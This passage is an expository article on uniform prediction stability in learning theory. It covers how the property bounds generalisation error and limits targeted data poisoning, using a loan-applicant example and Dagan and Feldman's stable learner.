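# Uniform prediction stability: how it bounds generalisation error and the effect of poisoned training data

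## Background: learners, poisoned training data and distance between predictions

A machine learning algorithm has uniform prediction stability when replacing any one training example changes the probabilities of its possible predictions, at every input, by no more than a small fixed amount. This property limits how much better the algorithm can perform on its training data than on new data. It also limits how much someone who tampers with a few training records can change a chosen prediction. Both results use a few ideas from learning theory and the study of privacy, and a loan decision can illustrate most of them.

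A lender keeps records of past loans. Each record pairs a description of a borrower (income, debts, years in work) with an outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A program trained on these records approves or refuses new applications. An applicant who expects a refusal could apply honestly but influence the records by repaying a few small loans in the names of friends with similar finances, getting an old entry amended, or paying a clerk to change some outcomes. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a loan applicant of this kind to illustrate targeted data poisoning, an attack on training data meant to change one prediction.

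Altering a few training records can be enough to change a prediction. Gupta and colleagues took an image of a 0 from a public collection of handwritten digits and found that relabelling two of the thousands of training images as 4 allowed a linear classifier (one that compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff) to classify the 0 as a 4. They count the label changes needed for some linear classifier to fit the altered data and give the attacker's answer. A particular training procedure could produce a different classifier, so the attacker might need to change more than two labels.

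### The learner and its prediction

The training set is a list S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)) of n examples, where xᵢ describes a borrower and yᵢ is the borrower's label, 0 or 1. Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one example. A learner A takes a training set S and a test point x, which describes the new applicant, and returns a predicted label A(S, x).

The learner may use random numbers. For example, it might train on a random selection of the records, or compute a score and approve the applicant with that probability. Two runs on the same records and the same applicant can then give different predictions, so the learner's prediction at x is a probability distribution over labels. With two labels, a single number p, the probability of label 1, describes this distribution. Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, work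 in this setting and note that their results carry over to models that return a confidence level between 0 and 1. In the lending example, p can therefore also be read as a credit score.

A learner must be randomised for its predictions to change gradually as training records are replaced, because a deterministic learner's p is always 0 or 1. A deterministic learner might refuse the applicant when trained on one set and approve when trained on another of the same size. If we turn the first set into the second by replacing one record at a time, p jumps from 0 to 1 at some step, so replacing a single record reverses the decision.

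### Error and the number of examples

Learning theory usually assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution D, and that new applicants come from D as well. The error on new data is the probability of a wrong prediction on a fresh example,

L_D = Pr[A(S, x) ≠ y],

over both the draw of (x, y) and the learner's random numbers. The training error L_S is the average of Pr[A(S, xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] over the n training examples. The lender can compute L_S but not L_D, since D is unknown, and L_S is usually too optimistic. Imagine a learner that merely stores the records, looks up known borrowers and tosses a fair coin for everyone else. Its training error is 0 if no two records conflict, and its error is 1/2 on applicants who match no stored record. The difference L_D − L_S is the generalisation gap. A bound on the gap turns the known training error into a bound on the error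 on new data, which many authors call the generalisation error.

The lowest error the lender can achieve depends on which classifiers it considers. One simple class is the thresholds on a line. For each value of a, this class contains the classifier that approves applicants whose income is at least a and refuses the rest. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class makes no errors, so some income level would separate those who repay from those who default. The agnostic setting assumes nothing about D. Some well-paid borrowers may default, and even the best threshold might be wrong about 8% of applicants.

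A learner's excess error is its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. If the learner is wrong about 10% of applicants and the best threshold is wrong about 8%, the excess error is 0.02. Any learner can do badly with an unlucky sample, so the usual guarantee is that the excess error is at most α with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of S, where β is small. This is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to α.

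The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples that a learner needs to give this guarantee, whatever D may be. It depends on how rich the class is. When there are two labels, the right measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can label the set in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) gives a short proof that thresholds have d = 1, although there are infinitely many of them. A single income can receive either label, because the cutoff can be below it or above it. Two incomes cannot receive every labelling, because no cutoff approves the lower and refuses the higher. Discs in the plane have d = 3, and linear classifiers on m features have d = m + 1.

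The number of adjustable parameters in a class does not determine its VC dimension d. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) includes an exercise on a class of sine curves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The textbook also states the central theorem that a class of two-label classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) starts from the standard bounds, which are, up to constants and logarithms, d/α examples in the realizable setting and d/α² in the agnostic one. For α = 0.01, these are 100d and 10,000d examples, without any stability requirement.

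### Total variation distance

Suppose the learner approves the applicant with probability 0.70 when it trains on the true records, and with probability 0.73 after the applicant has altered one of them. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q measures such a change:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

An event is any set of outcomes, so two labels give four events. The probability of approval rises by 0.03, and the probability of refusal falls by 0.03, from 0.30 to 0.27. The events "either label" and "neither label" keep their probabilities of 1 and 0. The distance is the largest of these changes, 0.03. For any two coins, it is the difference between their biases.

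With more labels, the probability of a set of labels can change by more than that of any single label. Suppose a learner assigns applicants to four risk grades with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a change in the data shifts these to 0.43, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.07. Each grade's probability changes by 0.03, but the probability of being in one of the top two grades rises by 0.06, from 0.70 to 0.76. The total variation distance is this 0.06 difference, which is also half the sum of the four absolute differences.

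This distance suits the applicant's case because "the lender makes a mistake" is itself an event. If refusal is the right answer, the probability of a mistake rises from 0.70 to 0.73, and no later use of the label can increase this difference. Equivalently, the learner can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and approve if u is below p. With the same u, the two training sets lead to different decisions only if u falls between 0.70 and 0.73, which happens about 30 times in 1,000. Uniform prediction stability requires this distance to be at most γ, the stability rate, with the same γ for all neighbouring datasets and all applicants.

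### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy for computations on personal data, compares the same pair of distributions mainly by their ratio. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) defines a randomised algorithm M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set T of outputs, Pr[M(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ T] + δ. For the two coins, the largest ratio is that of the refusal probabilities, 0.30/0.27 ≈ 1.11, so ε ≈ 0.105 is enough with δ = 0. A change in refusal probability from 0 to 0.03 gives the same total variation distance, but no finite ε satisfies the condition with δ = 0. When ε = 0, the condition is equivalent to a bound of δ on the total variation distance. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) states this link for randomised algorithms in general, and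 Dagan and Feldman state it for predictions. A bound on δ alone is a weak privacy guarantee. Vadhan gives the example of an algorithm that publishes a random row of the dataset half of the time. Any one person's row appears with probability only 1/(2n), so the total variation distance between neighbouring datasets is tiny, but half of all runs, on average, publish somebody's record. Total variation is still a valid measure of how far a prediction can move, despite this weakness as a privacy guarantee.

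### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates availability attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, which change the prediction for a few chosen inputs. In an early availability attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam full of words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Such damage shows up in routine accuracy figures, but the applicant's attack may not show up there, because one wrong approval among thousands barely changes the lender's figures.

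Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, formally defined the targeted case, in which the attacker knows the test point x before choosing which examples to change, but the learner does not know which point is targeted. The error under attack takes the worst dataset for each test point separately, then averages over test points. This is a much harsher standard than accuracy on any one poisoned dataset. Suppose the lender decides 1,000 applications correctly, but each applicant could change one record to reverse the decision on their own application and no other. Each poisoned dataset then produces one mistake in 1,000, but the error under instance-targeted poisoning is 100%.

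Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. Gao and colleagues define four types, who respectively replace examples, only flip labels, add examples and remove examples. Each can make changes up to a fixed number, the poisoning budget k. As a fraction of a training set of n examples, the budget is η = k/n, so 5 records out of 10,000 give η = 0.0005. In the lender's case, a friend's new loan is an addition, an amended entry is a replacement, and a borrower's successful request to delete a file is a removal.

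Uniform prediction stability deals with replacing one training example, and flipping a label is a special case of this. A replacement amounts to one removal followed by one addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use this to show that if removing any one example changes the loss (the numerical penalty for a prediction) by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β. A bound on replacements does not automatically give a bound on removals, because it compares only datasets of equal size.

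The effect of poisoning also depends on whether the attacker knows the learner's random numbers. Suppose again that the learner approves an application when u is below p. If an applicant knows that u will be 0.71, moving p from 0.70 to 0.73 turns a certain refusal into a certain approval. If the applicant must alter the records before the learner draws u, the same change raises the chance of approval by three percentage points. Gao and colleagues call an attacker without this knowledge "weak", and a bound on the prediction distribution applies directly only to that attacker.

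### Origins of the property

Stability was first used in learning theory to estimate error. Bousquet and Elisseeff trace the first results to work in the 1970s by Rogers, Devroye and Wagner on rules such as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the k training examples closest to the test point. The class of classifiers this rule can produce has infinite VC dimension d, so bounds in terms of d are useless for it. Rogers and Wagner instead bounded the error using the fact that each prediction depends on few examples. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability, under which removing any one example from any training set changes the loss at any point by at most β. They used it to bound the generalisation gap of several standard methods, including support vector machines and ridge regression.

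Dwork and Feldman's work on prediction stability was motivated by privacy. Many organisations, such as credit bureaus, keep their models private and only answer queries through an interface, but this alone does not protect the people in the training data. Shokri and colleagues had shown in 2017 that queries to Amazon's and Google's prediction services were enough to infer whether a given record had been used in training. Dwork and Feldman studied the overhead of making a single answer differentially private, and introduced learners that are "uniformly prediction stable" with rate γ. Their condition limits how much one training record can change the prediction, whereas uniform stability limits how much it can change the loss. If no record can change the prediction much, a little added noise is enough to hide any one record's influence.

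Dagan and Feldman studied uniform prediction stability for classifiers with randomised labels, where it becomes a bound on total variation distance, and worked out how much extra data it requires. They also remark in their introduction that this stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning, but they do not quantify it.

Statisticians often use a weaker notion of stability. For example, Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, measure the average squared change in an algorithm's output when a randomly chosen record is removed from the data. An average is adequate for accidental changes, but the applicant picks the record that matters most, and only a worst-case bound covers that choice. Barber and Samworth also cite earlier results showing that experiments cannot certify stability when data are limited. A lender therefore cannot establish stability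 by retraining on altered records and needs a proof based on how the learner works.

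## The definition and its immediate consequences

Such a proof needs an exact statement of the property. A learner A has uniform prediction stability with rate γ if

TV(A(S, x), A(S′, x)) ≤ γ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every test point x. The stability rate is the smallest γ for which this holds.

The inequality holds for every combination of original records, replacement record and applicant. It does not involve the distribution D, so it holds even when some records are forged or new applicants no longer resemble past borrowers. Every learner satisfies it with γ = 1, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A lender that ignores its records and approves everyone with probability 0.7 has γ = 0, and useful learners have values in between.

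### Equivalent forms for two labels

Write p_S(x) for the probability of label 1 at x after training on S. With two labels, the condition becomes

|p_S(x) − p_S′(x)| ≤ γ.

Dwork and Feldman state the property in this numerical form (Definition 4.4) for learners whose output at x is a real number. For classification, they clip the output to [0, 1] and read the result as the probability of label 1. Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so it preserves the rate. Dagan and Feldman write one inequality for each label y, Pr[A(S, x) = y] ≤ Pr[A(S′, x) = y] + γ. Since S and S′ can be swapped, this limits the change in both directions, and with two labels it is equivalent to the numerical form.

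The learner's expected 0-1 loss at (x, y) is the probability that it predicts the wrong label, which is 1 − p_S(x) if the borrower repays and p_S(x) if the borrower defaults. In both cases, replacing a record changes the loss by exactly |p_S(x) − p_S′(x)|. Uniform prediction stability for two labels is therefore the same as uniform stability of the expected 0-1 loss. *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (2022) credits the extension of uniform stability to randomised learners to Elisseeff and colleagues in 2005, and states it for removing an example rather than replacing one. In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), a function M(S, z) has uniform stability γ if replacing one example of S changes its value by at most γ at every point z. This definition covers both the loss and the probability of label 1, since M can be either.

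For other losses the two rates can differ. Suppose the lender scores its forecasts by the squared loss (p − y)², and one altered record moves p from 0.70 to 0.73. The loss rises by 0.043 (from 0.490 to 0.533) if the borrower defaults and falls by 0.017 (from 0.090 to 0.073) if the borrower repays. The larger of the two changes is always between one and two times the change in p, so a bound on either one gives a bound on the other. Dwork and Feldman add that every proof of loss stability they know of bounds the change in the prediction as a step, so those proofs can be reused for prediction stability.

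### More than two labels

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) defines uniform stability by bounding the change in each label's probability separately. When there are many labels, this is weaker than bounding the total variation distance. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into 1,000 risk grades. On one dataset the learner picks uniformly among the first 500 grades, each with probability 0.002, and on a neighbouring dataset it picks uniformly among the other 500. No grade's probability changes by more than 0.002, but the total variation distance is 1 because the two datasets never lead to the same grade.

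With m labels, a per-label bound of γ allows a total variation distance of up to γ⌊m/2⌋, because the total increase in probability equals the total decrease, and either the labels that rise or the labels that fall number at most ⌊m/2⌋. For two or three labels, bounding each label's change by γ is therefore equivalent to bounding the total variation distance by γ.

A per-label bound is still enough to control the probability of a mistake, because this is one minus the probability of predicting the right label, so both change by the same amount. The per-label bound is not enough when several outcomes would satisfy the attacker, for example when an applicant would be happy with any of the best 500 grades. The total variation bound covers any such set of outcomes.

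### Why randomness or soft outputs are necessary

If a deterministic classifier's label for at least one input depends on the training data, then γ = 1. As in the earlier argument, take two datasets that give different labels for that input and turn one into the other by replacing one record at a time. At least one of these replacements must take p from 0 to 1.

Kutin and Niyogi (2002) describe this as a limit on Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*. They show that a learner that outputs only the labels −1 and 1 and has uniform stability below 1 must return the same classifier for every training set. Hopkins and Moran (2025) use the same path of similar datasets in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* to explain why any sufficiently stable algorithm is either randomised or constant.

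The rate can be 1 even when the fitted model barely changes. Kutin and Niyogi describe a threshold learner for inputs between 0 and 1. It finds the highest input a with a negative label and the lowest input b with a positive one, and places its cutoff at a + x̄(b − a), where x̄ is the average input. Suppose a = 0.40, b = 0.43 and x̄ = 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.415. If one of 1,000 inputs rises by 0.2 without affecting a or b, the average rises by 0.0002 and the cutoff by 0.000006. Almost all applicants get the same decision as before, but an applicant whose input lies between the old and new cutoffs goes from certain approval to certain refusal.

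A learner can avoid the jump by drawing its label at random with probability p, or by reporting p as a score. If the lender then approves everyone with a score above 1/2, the decision is deterministic again, so it has rate 1 unless the data never affect it. The score can still be stable with rate γ, and then replacing one record can reverse the decision only where p is within γ of 1/2.

The amount of randomness also limits the rate. If the learner tosses b fair coins, p is always a multiple of 1/2ᵇ, so any nonzero change in p is at least 1/2ᵇ. A rate of 0.01 therefore requires at least seven tosses, unless p doesn't depend on the data. Hopkins and Moran count random bits for a related property called replicability, which requires two runs on fresh samples, with the same random bits, to agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. A replicable learner needs a number of bits fixed by the task plus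 about log₂(1/ρ) more, so halving ρ takes roughly one extra bit.

### A floor of 1/n

Replacing records one at a time also gives a lower limit on γ for randomised learners. Suppose one dataset of n records makes the learner certain to refuse an applicant, and another makes it certain to approve. At most n replacements turn the first dataset into the second, and p changes by 1 in total. Some single replacement must therefore change p by at least 1/n, so γ ≥ 1/n. If the two datasets differ in only k records, the lower limit rises to 1/k.

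An accurate learner cannot have a stability rate γ much below 1/n. Suppose that all applicants share one description x, and that the class contains a classifier that approves x and another that refuses it. If everyone repays, the training set is n copies of (x, 1), and a learner with excess error at most α must approve with probability at least 1 − α. If everyone defaults, the training set is n copies of (x, 0), and the learner must approve with probability at most α. Changing the n labels one at a time turns the first training set into the second, and each change shifts the approval probability by at most γ, so γ ≥ (1 − 2α)/n. With α = 0.01 and n = 10,000, γ is at least 0.000098.

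A learner that picks one of the n records at random and copies its outcome reaches the floor of 1/n. Its p is the fraction of past borrowers who repaid, so one replacement moves p by at most 1/n. But it ignores the applicant's description, so it cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. A learner that picks only among the k borrowers most similar to the applicant can distinguish them, but its rate rises to 1/k. Replacing one record changes at most one member of that group, so p moves by at most 1/k, and the rate can't be lower because k replacements are enough to take p from 0 to 1. With 10,000 records and k = 100, the rate is 0.01, a hundred times the floor.

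### Stability of the prediction and of the whole model

Uniform prediction stability concerns one applicant at a time. A stronger condition covers the entire random classifier h that the learner produces, with its labels for all possible applicants. It requires that changing one example move the distribution of h by at most ρ in total variation distance. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) uses this condition to study how to remove deleted records from a trained model.

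If replacing one training example changes the distribution of the classifier h by at most ρ in total variation distance, the learner also has prediction stability with rate ρ. This holds because total variation distance bounds the change in the probability of every event about h, such as h approving a particular applicant.

The converse fails because small shifts at many points add up. Suppose there are 10,000 possible applicants, and h decides each case by an independent coin flip. The probability of approval is 0.50 for every applicant under one dataset and 0.53 under a neighbouring dataset. The distance at each applicant is only 0.03, but the total number of approvals is about 5,000 in the first case and 5,300 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both. The event "more than 5,150 approvals" has probability about 0.001 under the first dataset and 0.999 under its neighbour,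 so the distributions of the whole model are almost as far apart as possible.

Rare approvals add up faster. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) notes that the distributions of two independent draws can be at most twice as far apart as those of a single draw. If each coin's chance of approval rises from 0 to 0.03, the chance of at least one approval rises from 0 to 0.059 with two coins, close to the limit of 0.06, and to 0.95 with 100 coins.

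The result also depends on how the learner shares its random numbers among applicants. In the 10,000-applicant example, suppose the learner draws a single number u and approves everyone if u is below 0.50 (0.53 after the replacement). Each applicant's approval probabilities are the same as before, but the whole models are now only 0.03 apart. The distribution of a single prediction therefore does not determine the model's stability.

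Prediction stability is enough to guard against an applicant who wants to change one decision. A lender that publishes its model, or answers many queries from someone who combines the answers, needs a guarantee that covers all the predictions jointly. The difference between the two guarantees also matters for privacy.

A bound on how much the whole model changes can also greatly overstate how much its predictions change. Barber and Samworth show this for ensembles that average many models, each trained on a random subset of the records. Suppose there are 1,001 records and each subset contains any given record with probability 1/2. Removing a record then moves the distribution over subsets by 1/2 in total variation distance. This distance alone guarantees only that the average squared change in the ensemble's prediction is at most 1/4. A direct analysis lowers the bound to 1/4,000.

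That smaller figure is an average over all the records that could be removed. Suppose every model in the ensemble outputs 1 if its subset contains record 1, and 0 otherwise. Removing record 1 lowers the ensemble's output from 1/2 to 0, and removing any other record leaves it unchanged. The average squared change is 1/4,004, which is within the bound, but an attacker who can tamper with record 1 can shift the prediction by 1/2.

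### Weaker notions of stability

Many definitions of stability use averages where uniform prediction stability uses worst cases. They suit other purposes, and some have confusingly similar names. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call a learner uniformly stable if the change in loss, averaged over the n positions of the replaced example, is small for all datasets and test points. A learner that always copies the outcome of the first record has a rate of 1/n under their definition, since the other n − 1 records have no effect. Under uniform prediction stability, its rate γ is 1, because replacing the first record can change the decision on every application.

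The average change in loss is still enough for estimating error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define a version of stability in which the original and replacement examples are drawn at random from D and the loss is measured at the replacement example. They prove that the average change in loss then equals the expected generalisation gap. Kutin and Niyogi argue that uniform stability is too restrictive for this purpose, because natural learners such as their threshold rule violate it. They show that the gap is small with high probability if most replacements have little effect on the loss at points in the training set. Their criticism is fair when the data are random draws, but an attacker does not replace records at random.

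An example from Kutin and Niyogi shows the difference. A learner returns the recorded label for anyone in its training set and label 1 for everyone else. If descriptions are detailed enough that no two borrowers match, replacing a record with a random one never changes the prediction for a random new applicant. But a rival who wants a particular applicant refused can always succeed by inserting a record with that applicant's description and label 0. The learner also generalises badly, like the record-storing learner described earlier.

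This learner perfectly satisfies the definition of prediction stability in *Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019), which requires that a learner's thresholded labels rarely differ when the dataset, the replacement record and the test point are all random. Huang and Vishnoi were concerned with reliability, because earlier work had found that fair classifiers, which limit differences in outcomes between groups, varied considerably with the random split of the data into training and test sets. They added a penalty on model complexity and counted the test predictions that differed between classifiers trained on two random training sets. For one method the count fell from 70 to 25, while accuracy fell by at most 1.5%. A lender can use this measure to see how much its decisions depend on which records happened to be sampled, but it is little help in judging the effect of an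 applicant who designs a record to change those decisions.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting guaranteed error bars around predictions, uses a similar average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls an algorithm stable if, when all the data are drawn independently from one distribution, removing one example moves the prediction at a fresh test point by more than ε with probability at most δ. Averaging the outcomes of the K nearest neighbours satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = K/n, since removing an example has no effect unless it is one of the K neighbours.

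This condition gives a coverage guarantee for the jackknife, which refits the model without each record in turn and uses the resulting errors to set the width of its error bars. If the target coverage is 1 − α, where α is the permitted share of misses, the bars, widened by ε, contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α − 2√δ − 1/(n + 1). With K = 10, n = 10,000 and a target of 90%, the guaranteed probability is just under 84%. A random removal changes the prediction at most once in 1,000 times. But if an attacker replaces a distant record with one that matches the applicant, the new record always enters the group of ten, and with outcomes between 0 and 1 it can move the prediction by as much as 0.1.

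Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, keep the worst case that matters most for poisoning. Their prediction stability is

λ = E[ max over S′ of Pr(A(S, x) ≠ A(S′, x)) ],

where the average is over the clean dataset S and the test example (x, y), and S′ ranges over all datasets within the poisoning budget of S. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker sees both the records and the applicant before choosing S′. The error under attack is then at most the ordinary error plus λ.

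λ is small only if the learner uses the same random numbers on S and S′. If two runs approve independently with probabilities 0.70 and 0.73, they disagree 41% of the time, even though their probabilities differ by only 0.03. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore have the learner compare p with one shared random number, as in the earlier example with u, which reduces the disagreement to 3%. With this construction, a rate of γ gives λ ≤ kγ for a budget of k replacements.

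A small λ is enough to bound the average error under targeted poisoning, but it does not protect every individual. If one kind of applicant makes up one in 10,000 of the population, an attacker could completely control decisions about that group while adding only 0.0001 to λ. A bound on γ also applies to those applicants.

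## Building a stable learner and what it costs in data

A lender can make any learner stable by basing each decision on a small random part of its records, so that replacing one record usually has no effect. This wastes data, because most records play no part in a given decision. Dagan and Feldman found a method that needs less data. It uses a small random part of the records to produce a list of candidate classifiers, and all the records to choose among them. A lender that fits a score by minimising a convex loss can often get stability from the fitting procedure itself.

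### Random subsets and disjoint parts

Suppose the lender has a deterministic learner, whose rate is 1. The lender draws m of its n records at random, trains on those alone, and applies the resulting classifier to the applicant. We can find the new rate by comparing two runs that draw the same m positions, one on the original data and one with record i replaced. If position i is not drawn, both runs train on the same records and give the same label. Position i is drawn with probability m/n, so the prediction distributions are at most m/n apart in total variation distance. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, this gives γ = 0.01.

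The lender could instead split its records into r equal parts, train one model on each, and pick a model at random for the applicant. Replacing one record changes one part and therefore one model, which the lender picks with probability 1/r, so γ = 1/r. The rate is the same if the lender reports the fraction of models that approve as a score. Dwork and Feldman prove more generally that, for learners that output numbers, averaging r models, each with rate γ, gives a rate of γ/r. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, so the expected loss does not rise. Training takes r times as many records and r times as long. The bound on the probability of a bad outcome rises from β to rβ, since any of the parts may be an unlucky sample.

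Taking a majority vote of the r models would undo the stability, because the decision would be deterministic again. Voting can also reduce accuracy in the agnostic setting, as Dwork and Feldman point out. For example, suppose groups A, B and C each contain 10% of applicants, and three models err on A and B, on B and C, and on A and C. Each model is wrong about 20% of applicants, but the majority vote is wrong about all three groups, or 30%. Picking a model at random keeps the error at 20%.

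The subset must contain about d/α² records to train a model with excess error α in the agnostic setting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits Talagrand's 1994 bounds with showing that empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, needs only this order of records, without an extra logarithmic factor. Since the subset may be only a fraction γ of the data, the lender needs about d/(γα²) records in total. With d = 10, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the subset needs 4,000 records and the full dataset 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

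Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this method in 2010 to show that every learnable class has a uniformly stable learner. Dagan and Feldman knew of no other method that worked for every class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting the subset needs only d/α records, so the total falls to d/(γα), or 20,000 in the example. Dagan and Feldman's improvement therefore applies to the agnostic setting.

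### The exponential mechanism

Their learner relies on the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 for private data analysis. Given a finite list H of classifiers, it picks h with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · M(h)/2),

where M(h) is the number of mistakes that h makes on the training set and ε is a positive parameter. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) describes it as a differentially private counterpart of empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk minimisation always takes the classifier with the fewest mistakes, so one altered record can switch its choice. The exponential mechanism only shifts the odds. With ε = 0.1, a threshold with 800 mistakes is 1.05 times as likely as one with 801, 2.7 times as likely as one with 820, and 148 times as likely as one with 900.

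The choice is stable because replacing one record changes each M(h) by at most 1. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. The probability of choosing a classifier from any given set therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so it rises by at most e^ε − 1.

The choice is also accurate if the list is not too long. A classifier that makes more than t extra mistakes compared with the best one on the list has less than e^(−εt/2) times the best one's weight. The probability of picking any such classifier is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εt/2), where |H| is the length of the list. Setting this bound equal to β and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the number of extra mistakes is at most (2/ε) ln(|H|/β). *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) states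 this guarantee for general scores. For 51 candidates, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the bound is 171 extra mistakes, or 1.7% of 10,000 records. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies the bound by ten.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

Many classes are infinite, including the thresholds on a line, so the lender must first reduce the class to a finite list. Dagan and Feldman use a random subset of the records for this:

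1. Draw a random subset T of γn/2 records.
2. For every labelling that the class can give to the borrowers in T, put one classifier with that labelling on a list H_T.
3. Choose a classifier h from H_T by the exponential mechanism with ε = γ/4, counting mistakes on all n records, and predict h(x).

With 10,000 records and γ = 0.01, T contains 50 borrowers. If their incomes all differ, thresholds can label them in 51 ways, because anywhere from 0 to 50 of them can fall below the cutoff. The list therefore has 51 entries rather than 2⁵⁰. In general, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to (em/d)^d labellings of m points, where e ≈ 2.718 and m is larger than d + 1.

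The list must also contain a good classifier. If T has about (d/α) log(1/α) records, then with high probability any two classifiers that agree on all of T disagree on at most a fraction α of the full dataset. One classifier on the list agrees on T with the best classifier in the class, so it makes at most αn more training mistakes than the best one. T is too small to identify the best classifier, which takes about d/α² records, so the learner uses T only to build the list and compares the classifiers on it using all n records.

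The proof of stability again replaces record i and compares runs that draw the same positions. With probability 1 − γ/2, position i is outside T. Both runs then have the same list and differ only in their counts of mistakes, so the distribution of the chosen classifier moves by at most e^(γ/4) − 1, which is less than γ/2. With probability γ/2, position i is inside T. The two lists may then lead to completely different choices, so the distance is bounded only by its maximum, 1. The total is at most γ/2 + γ/2 = γ. For γ = 0.01, the two contributions are about 0.0025 and 0.005, so the true rate is at most 0.0075.

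The list depends on the borrowers' descriptions but not on their outcomes, so an attacker who can only flip a label cannot change it, and the bound for that attacker falls to γ/2. The random draw of T is essential against attackers who can also change descriptions, because the standard exponential mechanism's guarantee applies only to a fixed list. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* introduces a variant that allows the list to depend on the data.

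This argument does not depend on the test point x, so replacing one record changes the distribution of the entire classifier h by at most γ in total variation distance. The same is true of a learner that trains once on a random subset. The guarantee holds jointly for all applicants only if the lender draws h once and uses it for everyone. If it draws a new h for each applicant, the changes can add up, as they did with independent coin flips.

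### How many records the learner needs

The number of records n must satisfy three conditions. The subset T, with γn/2 records, must be large enough to supply a good candidate, which requires n to be about d/(γα). The exponential mechanism must not add too many mistakes, which requires n to be at least 2 ln|H_T|/(εα). Since ε is γ/4 and ln|H_T| is d times a logarithm, this is again of order d/(γα). Finally, training errors must be close to errors on new data for every classifier in the class, which takes about d/α² records with or without stability. Together these conditions give Dagan and Feldman's Theorem 1: a γ-stable agnostic learner exists with

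n = O( d log(1/α)/(γα) + (d + log(1/β))/α² ).

The list described above gives log(d/α) instead of log(1/α). A shorter list removes the d from the logarithm. It contains a close match on T for every classifier in the class, rather than an exact one.

In the running example, d/(γα) is 20,000 and d/α² is 4,000, so the total is 24,000 records instead of 400,000. This reduces the number of records by a factor of 1/(α + γ), which is about 17 here and approaches 20 as γ shrinks.

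Setting γ = α only about doubles the data needed, because the two terms are then equal. The total is about 2d/α², or 8,000 records in the example, against 4,000 for a learner with no stability requirement. Ordinary agnostic learning already needs d/α² records, and a fraction α of those is d/α, the subset size that the list requires. Dagan and Feldman therefore describe α-stability as essentially "for free". As γ falls below α, the stability term comes to dominate, and halving γ then nearly doubles the data needed. With n records, the lowest rate this learner can reach is of order d/(αn), which is d/α times the floor of 1/n, or 200 times in the example.

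These figures show how the number of records needed scales and are not realistic dataset sizes. With the constants in Dagan and Feldman's proof outline, the exponential mechanism alone would need about 4.1 million records for d = 10, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. Careful analysis could reduce this number. The figure of 400,000 for random subsets also omits a constant.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. In the same example, the Sauer–Shelah bound on the length of the list exceeds 10³⁷. A list of thresholds is short enough to search, but Dagan and Feldman note that the exponential mechanism has no efficient implementation in general. They leave open whether a general method can match their sample complexity with about as much computation as empirical risk minimisation. Training on random subsets uses more data, but a lender can do it with its existing training software.

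Hopkins and colleagues extend the method to problems that VC theory does not cover. They take any learner that works in the realizable setting, run it on every possible labelling of a random subset of descriptions, and apply the exponential mechanism to the resulting classifiers. In one of their examples, due to Benedek and Itai, descriptions are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The class contains the classifier that approves everyone and all classifiers that approve only a finite set of numbers. Its VC dimension is infinite, so Theorem 1 does not apply. If everyone repays, the classifier that approves exactly the numbers in the training set makes no training mistakes but is wrong about almost every new applicant. However, a learner in the realizable setting needs only one record, because it can approve everyone if the label is 1 and refuse everyone if it is 0. The reduction of Hopkins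 and colleagues turns this rule into a stable agnostic learner.

### A lower bound

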